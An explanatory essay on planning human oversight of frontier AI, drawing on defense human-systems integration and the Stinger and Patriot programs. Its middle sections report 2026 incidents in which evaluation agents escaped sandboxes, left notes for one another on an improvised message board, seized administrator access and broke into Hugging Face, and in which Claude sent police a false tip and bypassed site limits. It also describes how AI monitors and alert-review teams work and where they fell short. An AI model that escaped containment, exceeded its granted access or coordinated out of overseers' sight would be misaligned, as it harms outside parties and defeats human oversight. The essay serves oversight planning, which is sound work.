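# Planning human oversight early in frontier model development: lessons from defense human-systems integration

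## Human-systems integration, weapons programs and model development

Human-systems integration (HSI) is an engineering and management process that treats the people who run, maintain and support a system as part of its design. The US Defense Department developed it for weapons because the armed services kept buying equipment that ordinary soldiers could not properly operate or repair. Before a system is built, engineers work out what tasks people will have to do with it, how well they must do them, how many people are needed and what training they require. Later, they test whether real users can do those tasks.

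Developers of frontier AI models (the most capable models of their day) face a comparable planning problem. They depend on human oversight, which means people watching, judging, correcting or stopping what an AI system does. Oversight takes time, skill, tools and authority, and a developer that has not planned for it may end up with a system its staff cannot oversee adequately. The defense process, which has forty years of practice and many failures behind it, is one possible template for that planning.

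### The seven domains

The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, in its *Human Systems Integration Guidebook* (2022), divides the subject into seven domains:

- Manpower: how many people the system needs, such as two radar operators on each shift or three.
- Personnel: what aptitudes and experience those people must have, such as whether an average recruit can read the radar display.
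- Training: what they must learn and how, such as forty hours on a simulator before they touch the real set.
- Human factors engineering: the fit between equipment and human senses, hands and minds, such as a warning light where the operator already looks.
- Safety and occupational health: the accidents and illnesses the system could cause, such as hearing loss from a generator beside the operator's seat.
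- Force protection and survivability: whether people live through an attack, such as a hatch wide enough to escape through in body armor.
- Habitability: living and working conditions, such as bunks and ventilation on a ship that stays out for months.

The domains trade off against one another. If a service cuts the radar crew from three to two, each operator has more to do, so the service must find more capable people, train them longer or simplify the display. Someone has to make that trade-off deliberately, so HSI covers more than human factors engineering. Schwartz, Handley and colleagues, in *Human Systems Integration*, an entry in a systems-engineering reference wiki, warn that many organizations give the whole job to a human factors engineer, which can be a mistake if that person does not know the wider engineering process. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by leaving oversight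 to whoever designs the review screen, since the developer also has to decide how many reviewers will use it.

Manpower, personnel, training and human factors engineering apply to AI oversight almost unchanged. Safety and occupational health matters less, though some reviewers read violent or sexual material all day, which harms them. Habitability covers only shift patterns and a decent office. Force protection has no real counterpart for desk workers. One could extend it to reviewers whom an AI system tries to deceive, but that problem fits better under skills and tools.

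### MANPRINT and the Stinger missile

In the early 1980s, the US Army expected hundreds of new systems within five years but fewer able recruits, because birth rates had been low between 1965 and 1975 (Nelson, Schmitz and Promisel, 1984, *The Impact of Personnel Quality on STINGER Weapon System Performance*). In 1981, Congress's auditors warned that many weapons were of little value because the forces could not adequately operate, maintain or support them.

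At the request of General Maxwell Thurman, then the Army's head of personnel, the Army Research Institute traced the development of four systems: the Stinger anti-aircraft missile, a rocket launcher, the Black Hawk helicopter and the fault-detection equipment of the M1 tank. *Reverse Engineering* (Promisel, Hartel and colleagues, 1985) reported that nobody had ever defined "man-portable" for the Stinger, and that the studies meant to limit the gunner's workload had left out some of the gunner's tasks.

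The Army responded with MANPRINT (Manpower and Personnel Integration). *An Annotated Bibliography of MANPRINT-Related Assessments and Evaluations* (Middlebrooks, 2010) credits General Richard Thompson with coining the term in 1984 and dates the official directorate to 1987, while Schwartz and colleagues date the program's start to 1986. The rest of the Defense Department later adopted the approach.

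A popular story about the Stinger appears in *FIM-92A Stinger Weapons System*, a web page of the Federation of American Scientists. According to the page, the Army designed the missile to hit incoming aircraft more than 60 percent of the time, but soldiers in combat units would have managed only 30 percent if the Army had fielded the original design. The page cites no source for either figure.

The Army's own study supports the direction of the story and not its numbers. Nelson and colleagues did not count hits by soldiers in combat units. They treated the effectiveness of the whole system as a product:

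effectiveness of the system = effectiveness of the equipment × probability that the gunner performs every step correctly

The researchers estimated the gunner's part from two field tests, one over flat American terrain in good visibility and one in the mountains of West Germany in poor visibility. The test reports did not record the gunners' aptitude, but the testers had picked them for their ability, so the researchers assumed they had scored in the upper half on the Army's entrance test. For lower scorers, they used data from the Redeye, the Stinger's predecessor, whose gunners did much the same job. The median drop in performance was 13 percent for the group that scored just below the middle and 18 percent for the group below that.

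By this method, gunners with scores in the upper half reached the desired level in 14 of the 27 scenarios with usable data, or about 52 percent, though the study's summary gives 47 percent. Lower scorers, who made up 78 percent of actual Stinger operators, did not reach it in any of them.

That shortfall is serious, but it is a projection, and the level the Army wanted is classified. The study uses the figures 0.60 and 0.50 only to illustrate the arithmetic. If the equipment works 60 percent of the time and the system must succeed 50 percent of the time, the gunner must get everything right at least 83 percent of the time. Low aptitude alone also cannot produce the halving in the popular story, because an 18 percent reduction would lower a 60 percent hit rate only to about 49 percent.

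The selected gunners also fell short in nearly half the scenarios, so the job itself was part of the problem. Promisel and colleagues singled out three tasks as especially or needlessly hard: identifying the aircraft, judging its range, and "superelevation" (raising the aim before firing). A later version of the missile no longer required superelevation.

Nelson and colleagues argue that the Army could have done their analysis early in the Stinger's development, but it would have needed to collect the data first. The Redeye data they used came from tests in 1980, two years after the Army approved the Stinger for production. Redeye had been in service since 1967, so the Army could have run such tests before it settled the Stinger's design, but it had not asked the question they would have answered.

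### From need to use

A weapons program must pass a review, called a gate, before each new stage. Defense programs call the main gates milestones. The program manager, who is answerable for cost, schedule and performance, prepares the program for each gate, but a more senior official, the milestone decision authority, decides the outcome. For the largest programs, this is usually the civilian who heads acquisition for the service, and sometimes the under secretary responsible for acquisition across the department. For smaller programs, it is often the head of a portfolio of related weapons.

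A program starts with a service's description of something its forces cannot do, which military requirements officials approve. For needs that cut across the services, a new joint approval process replaced the old one in January 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. After approval, the decision authority can open concept work, in which analysts compare ways of meeting the need. At Milestone A the authority lets the program mature the technology and build prototypes, and at Milestone B it commits the program to full development.

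During development, a contractor designs the real system and testers try it out. Milestone C opens production, normally starting with a small batch so that ordinary troops can test the weapon under realistic conditions before the decision authority approves full-rate production. The Army also requires a check called materiel release before equipment goes to its units. Edwards (2026) reports in *Army Seeks to Accelerate Capability Delivery With New Materiel Release Policy* that the Army has given this decision to its portfolio acquisition executives, as part of a wider overhaul of acquisition that began in 2025. The weapon is then used and maintained, often for decades, and finally disposed of.

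The Stinger missile program illustrates these stages and how early questions about a weapon's operators are settled. The Army began work on the need in January 1970 and ran what would now be two separate concept phases at the same time, finishing in 1972. Tests in those years suggested that gunners could engage aircraft flying toward them but needed help telling friend from foe. The Army approved a formal statement of need in 1972 and awarded the development contract a few months later. The main tests took place in 1977, production was approved in 1978, and the missile entered service in 1981. The study of which soldiers could operate it well enough came out in 1984.

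Not every program follows this route. The department has had six acquisition pathways since 2020, and the choice among them depends on the urgency of the need, the maturity of the technology and whether the product is hardware or software. The Office of the Under Secretary considers HSI relevant to all six, but in 2022 its specialists were still working out what a program manager should do on each.

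### Instruction 5000.95

Defense Department Instruction 5000.95, *Human Systems Integration in Defense Acquisition*, dated 1 April 2022, currently requires program managers to run an HSI program from the first user requirements until the system's disposal. The aims are to get the best performance from the whole system, including its people, to lower its lifetime cost, and to make sure that its users can complete their missions. Managers must also weigh the HSI domains against one another so that data on human performance shapes the design. They must document the risks and bring HSI specialists into the working groups that write and review the program's documents.

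These are duties to plan, analyze and consult. None sets a level of human performance that a weapon must reach, and none by itself stops a program at a gate. Those levels belong in the program's requirements documents, which the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering tells managers to update as HSI work proceeds. If nobody writes a demanding requirement, a manager could carry out every duty in the instruction and still deliver a weapon that its users cannot handle.

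The instruction was still in force in September 2026. On 5 September, *DoW Issuances*, the official list of the Department of War (the name the Defense Department has used since September 2025), listed it with its original date and no recorded changes. In May, the department's public page, *Human Systems Integration*, still used the instruction's definition.

The rules around it are changing, though. The department amended its general instruction on acquisition pathways in April 2026, and GovWin IQ, in *Defense Acquisition Transformation Efforts Target Supporting Systems and Processes*, lists an update of the whole 5000 series among the planned reforms. GovWin IQ is a commercial service for government contractors, so the listing is only a hint that the series will be revised.

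### The stages of a frontier model

A frontier model also goes through stages, and people have different things to oversee at each one. The table matches each stage with the closest part of a weapons program.

| Stage of the model | Nearest stage of a weapons program | What human oversight means |
|---|---|---|
| Planning: the developer chooses the model's purpose, data, computing budget and safeguards | Need and concept | People decide which actions will require a person's approval, who may halt the work, and what staff and tools reviewers will need |
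| Pretraining: the model learns to predict text and other data from a very large collection | Development | Engineers watch the training run, test intermediate versions and can stop the run |
| Post-training: examples, ratings and rewards shape the model into an assistant or an agent that carries out tasks | Development | People write the standards, judge samples of the model's work and look for behavior that earns reward without doing the job |
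| Internal deployment: the developer's own staff use the model, often before the public can | Partly field testing, partly use | People review alerts, approve risky actions and cut off access |
| Release: the developer offers the model to customers | The production decision | Executives weigh the test evidence and can refuse |
| Operation: customers use the model | Use | Staff investigate misuse and incidents, and restrict or withdraw the model |

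Model development resembles a weapons program only loosely. A missile's designers know roughly what it will do before anyone builds it, whereas a developer learns much of what a model can do only by training it. The whole development sequence may also take months for a model, while the Stinger's took eleven years.

Internal deployment is the stage of model development that least resembles a weapons program. A weapon normally goes to war only after it has passed its tests. Fielding one earlier is an emergency measure, as when the Army, by FAS's account, suspended testing of a later Stinger version during the 1991 Gulf War and rushed the missile into the field. AI developers ordinarily use a model for real work inside the company before they decide whether to release it, sometimes giving it access to the code and computers they use to build the next model. If a developer's only serious gate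 is at release, the model starts this work without having passed one.

### An invented alert-review team

Later sections will return to an invented example with invented numbers. A developer uses a new model internally as a coding agent, and staff start 2 million agent sessions a day. A monitor (an automated system, often itself an AI model, that reads what the agents do) raises an alert on one session in 5,000, or 400 a day. A person needs 15 minutes to review each alert, so reviewing them all takes 100 hours of work every day, including weekends.

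The relevant HSI domains correspond to practical questions about this team. How many reviewers does the developer need? Must they be experienced programmers? How will they learn to recognize a dangerous session when most alerts are harmless? Does the screen show them enough of the session to judge it in 15 minutes?

The Stinger arithmetic also applies here. Suppose the monitor flags 60 percent of harmful sessions, and reviewers judge 83 percent of those correctly. The company then catches only about half of the harmful sessions, even though it might consider its monitor decent and its reviewers good.

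Decisions made before anyone hires a reviewer determine most of the workload. The people who decide how widely to deploy the agents set the number of sessions, and those who build the monitor choose how readily it raises an alert. The 15 minutes per review depend largely on what the engineers chose to log and how the review tool displays it. If the developer first thinks about staffing on the day the agents start work, the queue will grow by 100 hours a day during the months it takes to hire and train reviewers. An engineer could shorten the queue in an afternoon by making the monitor less sensitive, but this would also remove some real alerts.

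## How AI developers provide for human oversight today

OpenAI and Anthropic both set up some oversight of their models before using them internally. In 2026, each discovered that its models had done things its staff had missed or misjudged, and they added much of the oversight they now describe after those discoveries. Most of the additions are software, and the rest are rules about who must respond to an alert and how quickly, and who may stop a model's work.

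### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it used a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to monitor its staff's coding agents. The monitor received each full session, including the agent's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). It checked for misalignment, meaning behavior that goes against what the people in charge of the agent intended. OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9 percent of internal coding traffic. Most of the rest came from custom or local setups, which the company was working to include.

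OpenAI's monitor read sessions after the agents had acted, and OpenAI sent the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. IT Brief Australia, a technology news site that reported the system's early figures, said a faster monitor could eventually check an action before the agent takes it. In five months the monitor read tens of millions of sessions, and about 1,000 of them set off alerts of moderate severity, many because staff were trying to produce bad behavior as a test. The Safety Oversight team and the Security Incident Response and Investigation team reviewed these alerts. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI kept for rare and more serious cases such as coherent scheming.

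A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day. If each took 15 minutes to review, as in the invented example, they would take one person less than two hours a day. The invented developer needs 100 hours a day because it runs more sessions and its monitor raises at least four times as many alerts per session.

A low alert rate could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor misses much of what they do. OpenAI's one piece of evidence on this point is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, as well as others they did not report. That is a fairly easy test, because an employee must already have noticed the behavior. The evidence also covers only the equipment, which is the first factor in the Stinger calculation, and not the second, which is how often the two teams judged an alert correctly.

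In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe their external test of the system as it stood on 21 July. They found gaps in its coverage.

### The Hugging Face incident

The monitor mainly watched coding agents. OpenAI's most serious known oversight failure, in July 2026, came instead from its evaluations of what a model can do.

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the agents on isolated computers called sandboxes. The agents escaped and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

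OpenAI acknowledged on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its monitors did not run on these evaluations. The company also wrote that its earlier monitoring covered "a significant majority" of internal coding agent use. This is a weaker claim than 99.9 percent, although the two may measure different things.

People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before the break-in. The table uses dates from the longer technical report that OpenAI published the same day.

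| Date in 2026 | Who knew what | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, on which agents in separate runs left notes for one another. The team also saw agents reach the internet without permission. | The significance of this had not reached the leaders of the July response when they needed it. |
| 27 June | On-call responders traced a security alert to a hacking evaluation and found that its agents were using a message board. | They advised that nobody needed to stop the run. |
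| 5 July | Responders to an outage found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. Their leaders were unaware of the message board and of what the agents' communication meant. | They took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and closed the routes they knew of. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. |
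| 19–21 July | A new alert led responders to the agents' activity and, a day later, to the connection with Hugging Face. | They stopped the evaluations and told Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly on 21 July. |

The leaders who handled the July outage therefore lacked two pieces of information that others in the company had known, one for about 40 days and the other for eight. OpenAI has not explained where the information stopped. The first team may never have reported what it saw, or someone may have received the report without grasping its importance. A duty to report would fix the first problem, but the second calls for someone in the reporting chain who understands both security and model behavior.

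The decision of 27 June is harder to explain as a communication failure, because the responders had the relevant facts. The purpose of the evaluation may have misled them. Its agents were supposed to attack software, so some activity that looked like an attack was expected, and responders had to distinguish the attack the test called for from one that went beyond it. OpenAI concedes in its summary that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while the technical report says only "could have".

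The response on 19 July was also slow by the standard OpenAI has since adopted. The security tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluations at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, agents gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's research computers.

### What OpenAI changed

In its August documents, OpenAI promises clearer rules on which behavior staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. The company has connected its monitors to an alert system and aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

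On 27 June, the run continued because responders saw no need to stop it. Under this last rule, a severe alert stops the run unless responders can show that it is harmless, so a tired or uncertain person on a night shift no longer has to justify interrupting a colleague's expensive experiment.

The deadlines are still long compared with how fast the agents act. If staff used both periods in full, an hour could pass before a pause. On 11 July, the agents took 26 minutes to go from first seeing confidential data on a Hugging Face server to sharing the company's production credentials with one another. OpenAI is working on infrastructure that would end an evaluation if nobody answers a page within a short period, and it eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without a human decision.

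OpenAI's stronger argument is that it would now notice trouble sooner. It calculates that the monitoring in place by August would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But during the investigation, OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to detect exactly this sort of behavior, so the incident is no longer a fair test of how well the monitor would catch behavior it hadn't been prepared for. Staff also might not act on a page. On 27 June, a working alarm reached the right people, and they let the run continue.

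OpenAI also widened what it monitors. In August, it began requiring chain-of-thought monitoring for reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and evaluations when they involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. By 29 October, it was monitoring all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

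The October system has four automated layers, followed by human response. The first layer is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that read signals inside the model as it works. Next, a model reviews the activity, an agent investigates it, and a further automated investigation follows. The people who respond can expect fewer alerts than if they received everything the probes flagged, but they depend on all four layers to pass on the right ones. OpenAI tests the monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits its current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat the system.

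In September, OpenAI also published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how the company tracks, investigates and discloses such behavior. Six reports on cases from the previous six months accompanied it. According to its *Safety* news page, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a way "to track and stop AI workloads", on 9 November. This is probably the tool promised in the August report that would let responders halt every evaluation of a given type at once.

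### The false police tip at Anthropic

On 18 July, the day before OpenAI's responders began to uncover what its agents had done, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and one of those pages was a police page with a real form.

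The police marked the tip as spam. Anthropic found it only in late September, about ten weeks after the model had sent it, and notified the department on 7 October, as CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police, who learned the tip's source 81 days after it arrived, called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic published a wider report on 9 October about unintended actions by its models.

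OpenAI was delayed because the people leading its response did not learn what the warning signs meant, even though staff had noticed the signs in time. Anthropic took ten weeks to find out what its model had done, and another week or two to tell the people affected.

A planner could have anticipated this problem without knowing anything about the model's abilities. An agent that performs tasks on random live web pages will eventually reach a form whose submissions a real person reads. Before the work began, a planner using HSI would have asked which actions on a page would reach the outside world, who would check them and how soon.

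Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Claude had submitted other real forms and had worked around restrictions on websites, both in tests and in internal use. Cutting access removes the hazard from those evaluations, so nobody has to review submissions to real websites. The Army made a similar choice when it dropped superelevation from the Stinger gunner's job instead of looking for better gunners. However, tests without the live web resemble real use less closely, and internal use outside evaluations still needs some other protection.

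Anthropic had other incidents that summer. It searched 481 million transcripts and found four models that had reached the open internet during evaluations, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected, and some of them attacked real companies' systems. The same outside partner had built the evaluations in all four cases, and neither it nor Anthropic had made sure that the setup matched its description.

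No staff could do such a search by hand, since at 15 minutes each, 481 million transcripts would take one person about 60,000 working years. The search was possible only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts. Record-keeping is one part of oversight that a developer has to arrange beforehand, because nobody can review a session that left no record.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that the company built after these events. If the classifier detects a model aggressively probing or trying to escape its test environment, or unexpectedly gaining internet access, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's on-call responder must decide under time pressure whether to stop something that is still running, whereas the person at Anthropic has more time to work out what happened because the software has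 already stopped the task. However, false alarms do more harm under Anthropic's arrangement because each one ends a legitimate task.

Anthropic's coverage had at least one other gap. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the company's August 2026 risk report lists a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources were unmonitored and unrestricted.

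### Planned in advance or added afterwards

Some oversight is possible only after a model is in use. In January, months before the incidents, OpenAI researchers argued in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) that laboratory testing has a limit and some failures appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

By July, OpenAI had given a small number of staff a model trained to work on long tasks and found that it failed in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had not caught. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI then paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. This is close to a field trial in a weapons program, because the company limited the first use, watched it, and was prepared to withdraw the model.

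At the time of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI already had a monitor and knew that it was running hacking evaluations with reduced safeguards. It could have connected the monitor to those evaluations without foreseeing how the agents would escape. A company also does not need to know much about a model to decide who may stop a run or to make sure that one team's warnings reach another. OpenAI had an incident response plan before July, but afterwards it had to add a procedure for misalignment and settle which teams and decisions the plan covered.

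There was a practical case for leaving evaluations out, because OpenAI wanted to measure the models' maximum ability and safeguards that block dangerous actions would have distorted the measurement. That justifies turning off the blocking but not the monitoring, since a monitor that only reads the record and alerts a person doesn't restrict what the agent can do.

OpenAI set some of the rules for its Astra models earlier. In August, while it was still calling Astra an upcoming model, it required monitoring wherever models of that class had access to tools. The rule came before release but after first use. In July, a different model from the same family had already been running in an evaluation, where it used material left behind by other agents to regain administrator access to an internal service.

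OpenAI's more recent documents organize safeguards by stage. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, starts with containment during research, followed by alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, then release and incident response. *How we measure alignment* (2026), from 3 December, also includes monitoring during training and internal deployment as a regular part of its method. A future model should therefore be under more oversight on its first day of internal use than the research model was in May. More monitoring does not guarantee that enough people will be available to act on the alerts.

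### What developers publish about their reviewers

OpenAI has published more about its monitors than about the people who respond to their alerts. It has named the two teams that reviewed alerts in early 2026, and its August plan sets deadlines for notifying staff and for pausing a run. OpenAI also says that responders may end an experiment. In HSI terms, this partly describes the responders' job and authority.

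The plan does not specify how many people are on call or how long a responder takes to review an alert. Its two 30-minute limits apply to how long an alert may take to reach a person and how long that person may remain unsure before pausing the activity. These limits do not measure review time or show how many alerts one person can handle in a shift, a number a developer would need to decide how many people to hire.

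The plan also doesn't include a test of the human responders. OpenAI describes replaying the agents' recorded activity through its automated systems to see what those systems would have flagged. It could test the responders in a similar way, by giving them the evidence from 27 June mixed with harmless alerts and counting how many would stop the run.

OpenAI may have done all of this without publishing it. A company that runs a round-the-clock rota must know how many people are on it, and its alert system presumably records when each page went out and when someone answered. OpenAI also has reason not to publish the size of its night shift, which an attacker or a misaligned model could exploit. Leaving these details out of a public plan is therefore weak evidence about internal practice, although it prevents outsiders from judging whether the staffing is adequate. Similarly, Anthropic's account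 of its classifier establishes that a person receives an alert but leaves open how well that person can judge it. Neither company's documents are evidence of how well Google DeepMind provides for its reviewers.

The public record on OpenAI contains one real observation of reviewers at work, in the incident report. On 27 June, the alert was genuine and the responders correctly identified the evaluation behind it, but they advised against stopping a run that they should have stopped. One case is not enough to estimate an error rate, but it shows that the people who receive an alert can fail even when the equipment has worked and they have found the right facts.

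## Deciding which tasks people must perform

On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had to decide whether agents in a hacking evaluation had gone beyond the attack the test called for. Engineers on a weapons program should identify such decisions on paper, while they can still change the design if people would be unable to make one of them. This work has five steps: mission analysis, function analysis, function allocation, task analysis and the choice of critical tasks. MIL-STD-46855A is the military standard for it, and the Defense Department also issues short specifications for the reports that contractors deliver during the work.

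### From the mission to the critical tasks

Mission analysis starts from the statement of need and the service's plan for using the system. Engineers turn these into written scenarios. *Task Analysis*, a conference paper on the method, recommends including frequent situations, situations that stress users or equipment, and failures. For the invented alert-review team, the scenarios might include an ordinary day with 400 alerts, a day when a new version of the agent triples that number, a night when an agent starts copying passwords, and an hour when the monitor is down.

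In function analysis, engineers use the scenarios to list everything that must happen for the mission to succeed, without yet deciding who or what will do it. In the invented example, someone or something must record the sessions, pick out suspicious ones, judge them, stop the dangerous ones, warn anyone affected and decide when work can resume.

Function allocation means deciding which of these jobs go to people, which to machines and which to both. GEIA's *Human Engineering*, a bulletin from an electronics industry association, describes it as a cycle that engineers repeat, since a choice about one function changes the work left in the others. The results go into a Human Engineering Systems Analysis Report. According to EverySpec's *Human Engineering Systems Analysis Report* (1998), an entry in an online library of military specifications, the buyer uses this report to judge whether the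 roles given to operators and maintainers are appropriate and feasible. An AI developer that monitors its own agents has no outside buyer, so it would have to assign that judgment to someone other than the designers.

Task analysis takes each function that people will perform and breaks it into steps. PPI's *Task Analysis/Task Allocation Report* lists 23 things to record about each task, including the cue that starts it, the decision the person makes, the feedback they get, and the number of people required. Not every item applies to AI oversight; one covers work in chemical protective gear. The list has separate entries for the information a person needs and the information they will have, so designers can spot a gap between the two before anyone builds the display. The report is due 30 days before the preliminary design review, with an update due 30 days before the critical design review,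 when the design is nearly final.

Finally, engineers choose the critical tasks and describe them in a Critical Task Analysis Report. EverySpec's *Critical Task Analysis Report* (2013) defines a task as critical if people's failure to perform it to the system's requirements would probably raise costs or harm reliability, efficiency, effectiveness or safety. Read literally, this covers almost every task, since most mistakes reduce efficiency at least slightly. Engineers therefore have to decide how much harm makes a task critical.

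### The tasks left over

Function allocation easily goes wrong when designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, that this gives operators an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. The operators mostly have to monitor the automatic controls and take over when the controls fail.

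Taking over from automation is harder than running the plant by hand used to be. Operators usually have to do it when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual, but they have had less practice. Physical skills fade without use, and people learn how a plant behaves largely by controlling it and seeing the results. Operators also lack an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding quickly to an alarm has no time for that. She also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

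Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. If the designers installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator cannot check those decisions in detail and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

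A common way to allocate functions is the "Fitts list", which assigns each task to whichever does it better, person or machine. Bainbridge agreed with earlier critics that this is not enough, because it ignores how people and machines will work together and how people will keep up their skills. She recommended automatic shutdown where stopping the process is simple and inexpensive, and an automatic response to any failure that develops within seconds. If that response cannot be made reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, the plant should not be built. In other cases, she recommended that operators practice regularly, at the controls or on a simulator. The most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

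In 2017, the destroyer USS John McCain collided with an oil tanker, and ten sailors died. The US Navy's review found that designers tended to add automation without considering its effect on operators trained on older equipment, according to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software and military accidents.

Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to the hypothetical review team. An alert arrives every three or four minutes, so the reviewers would not be watching a quiet screen. But a truly dangerous session might be as rare for them as a plant failure, and they might never learn which alerts they had wrongly closed. Any reviewers who used to be programmers would also lose practice as agents took over the coding. However, a coding session is much easier to stop than an aircraft in flight, so the developer can often use the first remedy and have software pause the session, as Anthropic's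 classifier now does.

### The Patriot attacks of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defense system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is a first-hand account of how the Army came to rely on the system's automation. Hawley, an Army psychologist, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and took part in the Army's study of the human causes of the attacks.

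In semi-automatic mode, Patriot cannot fire until an operator authorizes the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. When the Army fielded it in 1984, crews were told not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, they had to intercept ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to control every step. According to Hawley, the Army trusted the automation far too much after that war.

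The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March, local time, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. The Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the Patriot crew fired in what they believed was self-defense. The aircraft's "friend or foe" identification had failed. Caplin (2004), a British defense minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause, and FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the ministry also identified Patriot's classification criteria, its firing doctrine and the crew's training as factors. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators concluded the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement.

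The operators could see the computer's conclusions, which MIT Technology Review describes as icons on a screen, but had little independent information to check them against. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that air defense systems did not share data in the way commanders assumed, and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", sometimes with a weak link even to its battalion headquarters.

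They also had very little time. Hawley writes that ballistic missile engagements are often too short for a crew to get permission from the Air Force. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the Army's study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Vane was not reporting measurements, but his description is close to the situation Bainbridge had described twenty years earlier.

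Training did not prepare the crews to challenge the software; the Defense Science Board found that the Army had taught them to trust it. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had let some of the skills needed to track aircraft "atrophy". Hawley adds that crews practiced set drills more than judgment.

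After the Tornado was lost, Patriot units began keeping their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which gave commanders time for a second look. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion's engagements ordered his batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor homed in on the F-18 instead.

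Commanders had introduced the standby rule as a safeguard, but it gave a new and dangerous task to someone who did not understand its effect or did not remember it under pressure. A task analysis of the order "bring your launchers to ready" could have been done in an afternoon, and it would have had to record what happened next in each mode. An AI developer that adds a human approval step after an incident should do the same analysis, because the new step may not do what the approver expects.

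The automation worked well against the threat it was built for. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and the Defense Science Board judged at least eight of the engagements successful. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, which the board describes as roughly 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. With so many friendly flights, Patriot could kill friendly crews even if its error rate were very low. AI monitors face a similar imbalance, since nearly all the sessions they read are harmless.

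The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement, supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley, however, thinks people supervise automation so poorly that it may be unreasonable to expect them to do it reliably, and that a system with a poorly trained crew is automatic in practice. The Army changed its training, but Hawley reports that similar errors occurred in later tests, especially when events departed from the script. He had warned against the automatic mode since 1992, so he has a position to defend, though the board and the Army's own briefing support him on training. Nobody can say how much better training alone would have helped, because the identification equipment and the communications also failed.

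### What people need in order to oversee AI

In 2025, researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German research center, to discuss human oversight of AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents the resulting framework. It treats oversight as deliberate work that an organization must assign to particular people, and analyzes it separately from the work those people oversee. Each has its own tasks, technology, people and organization.

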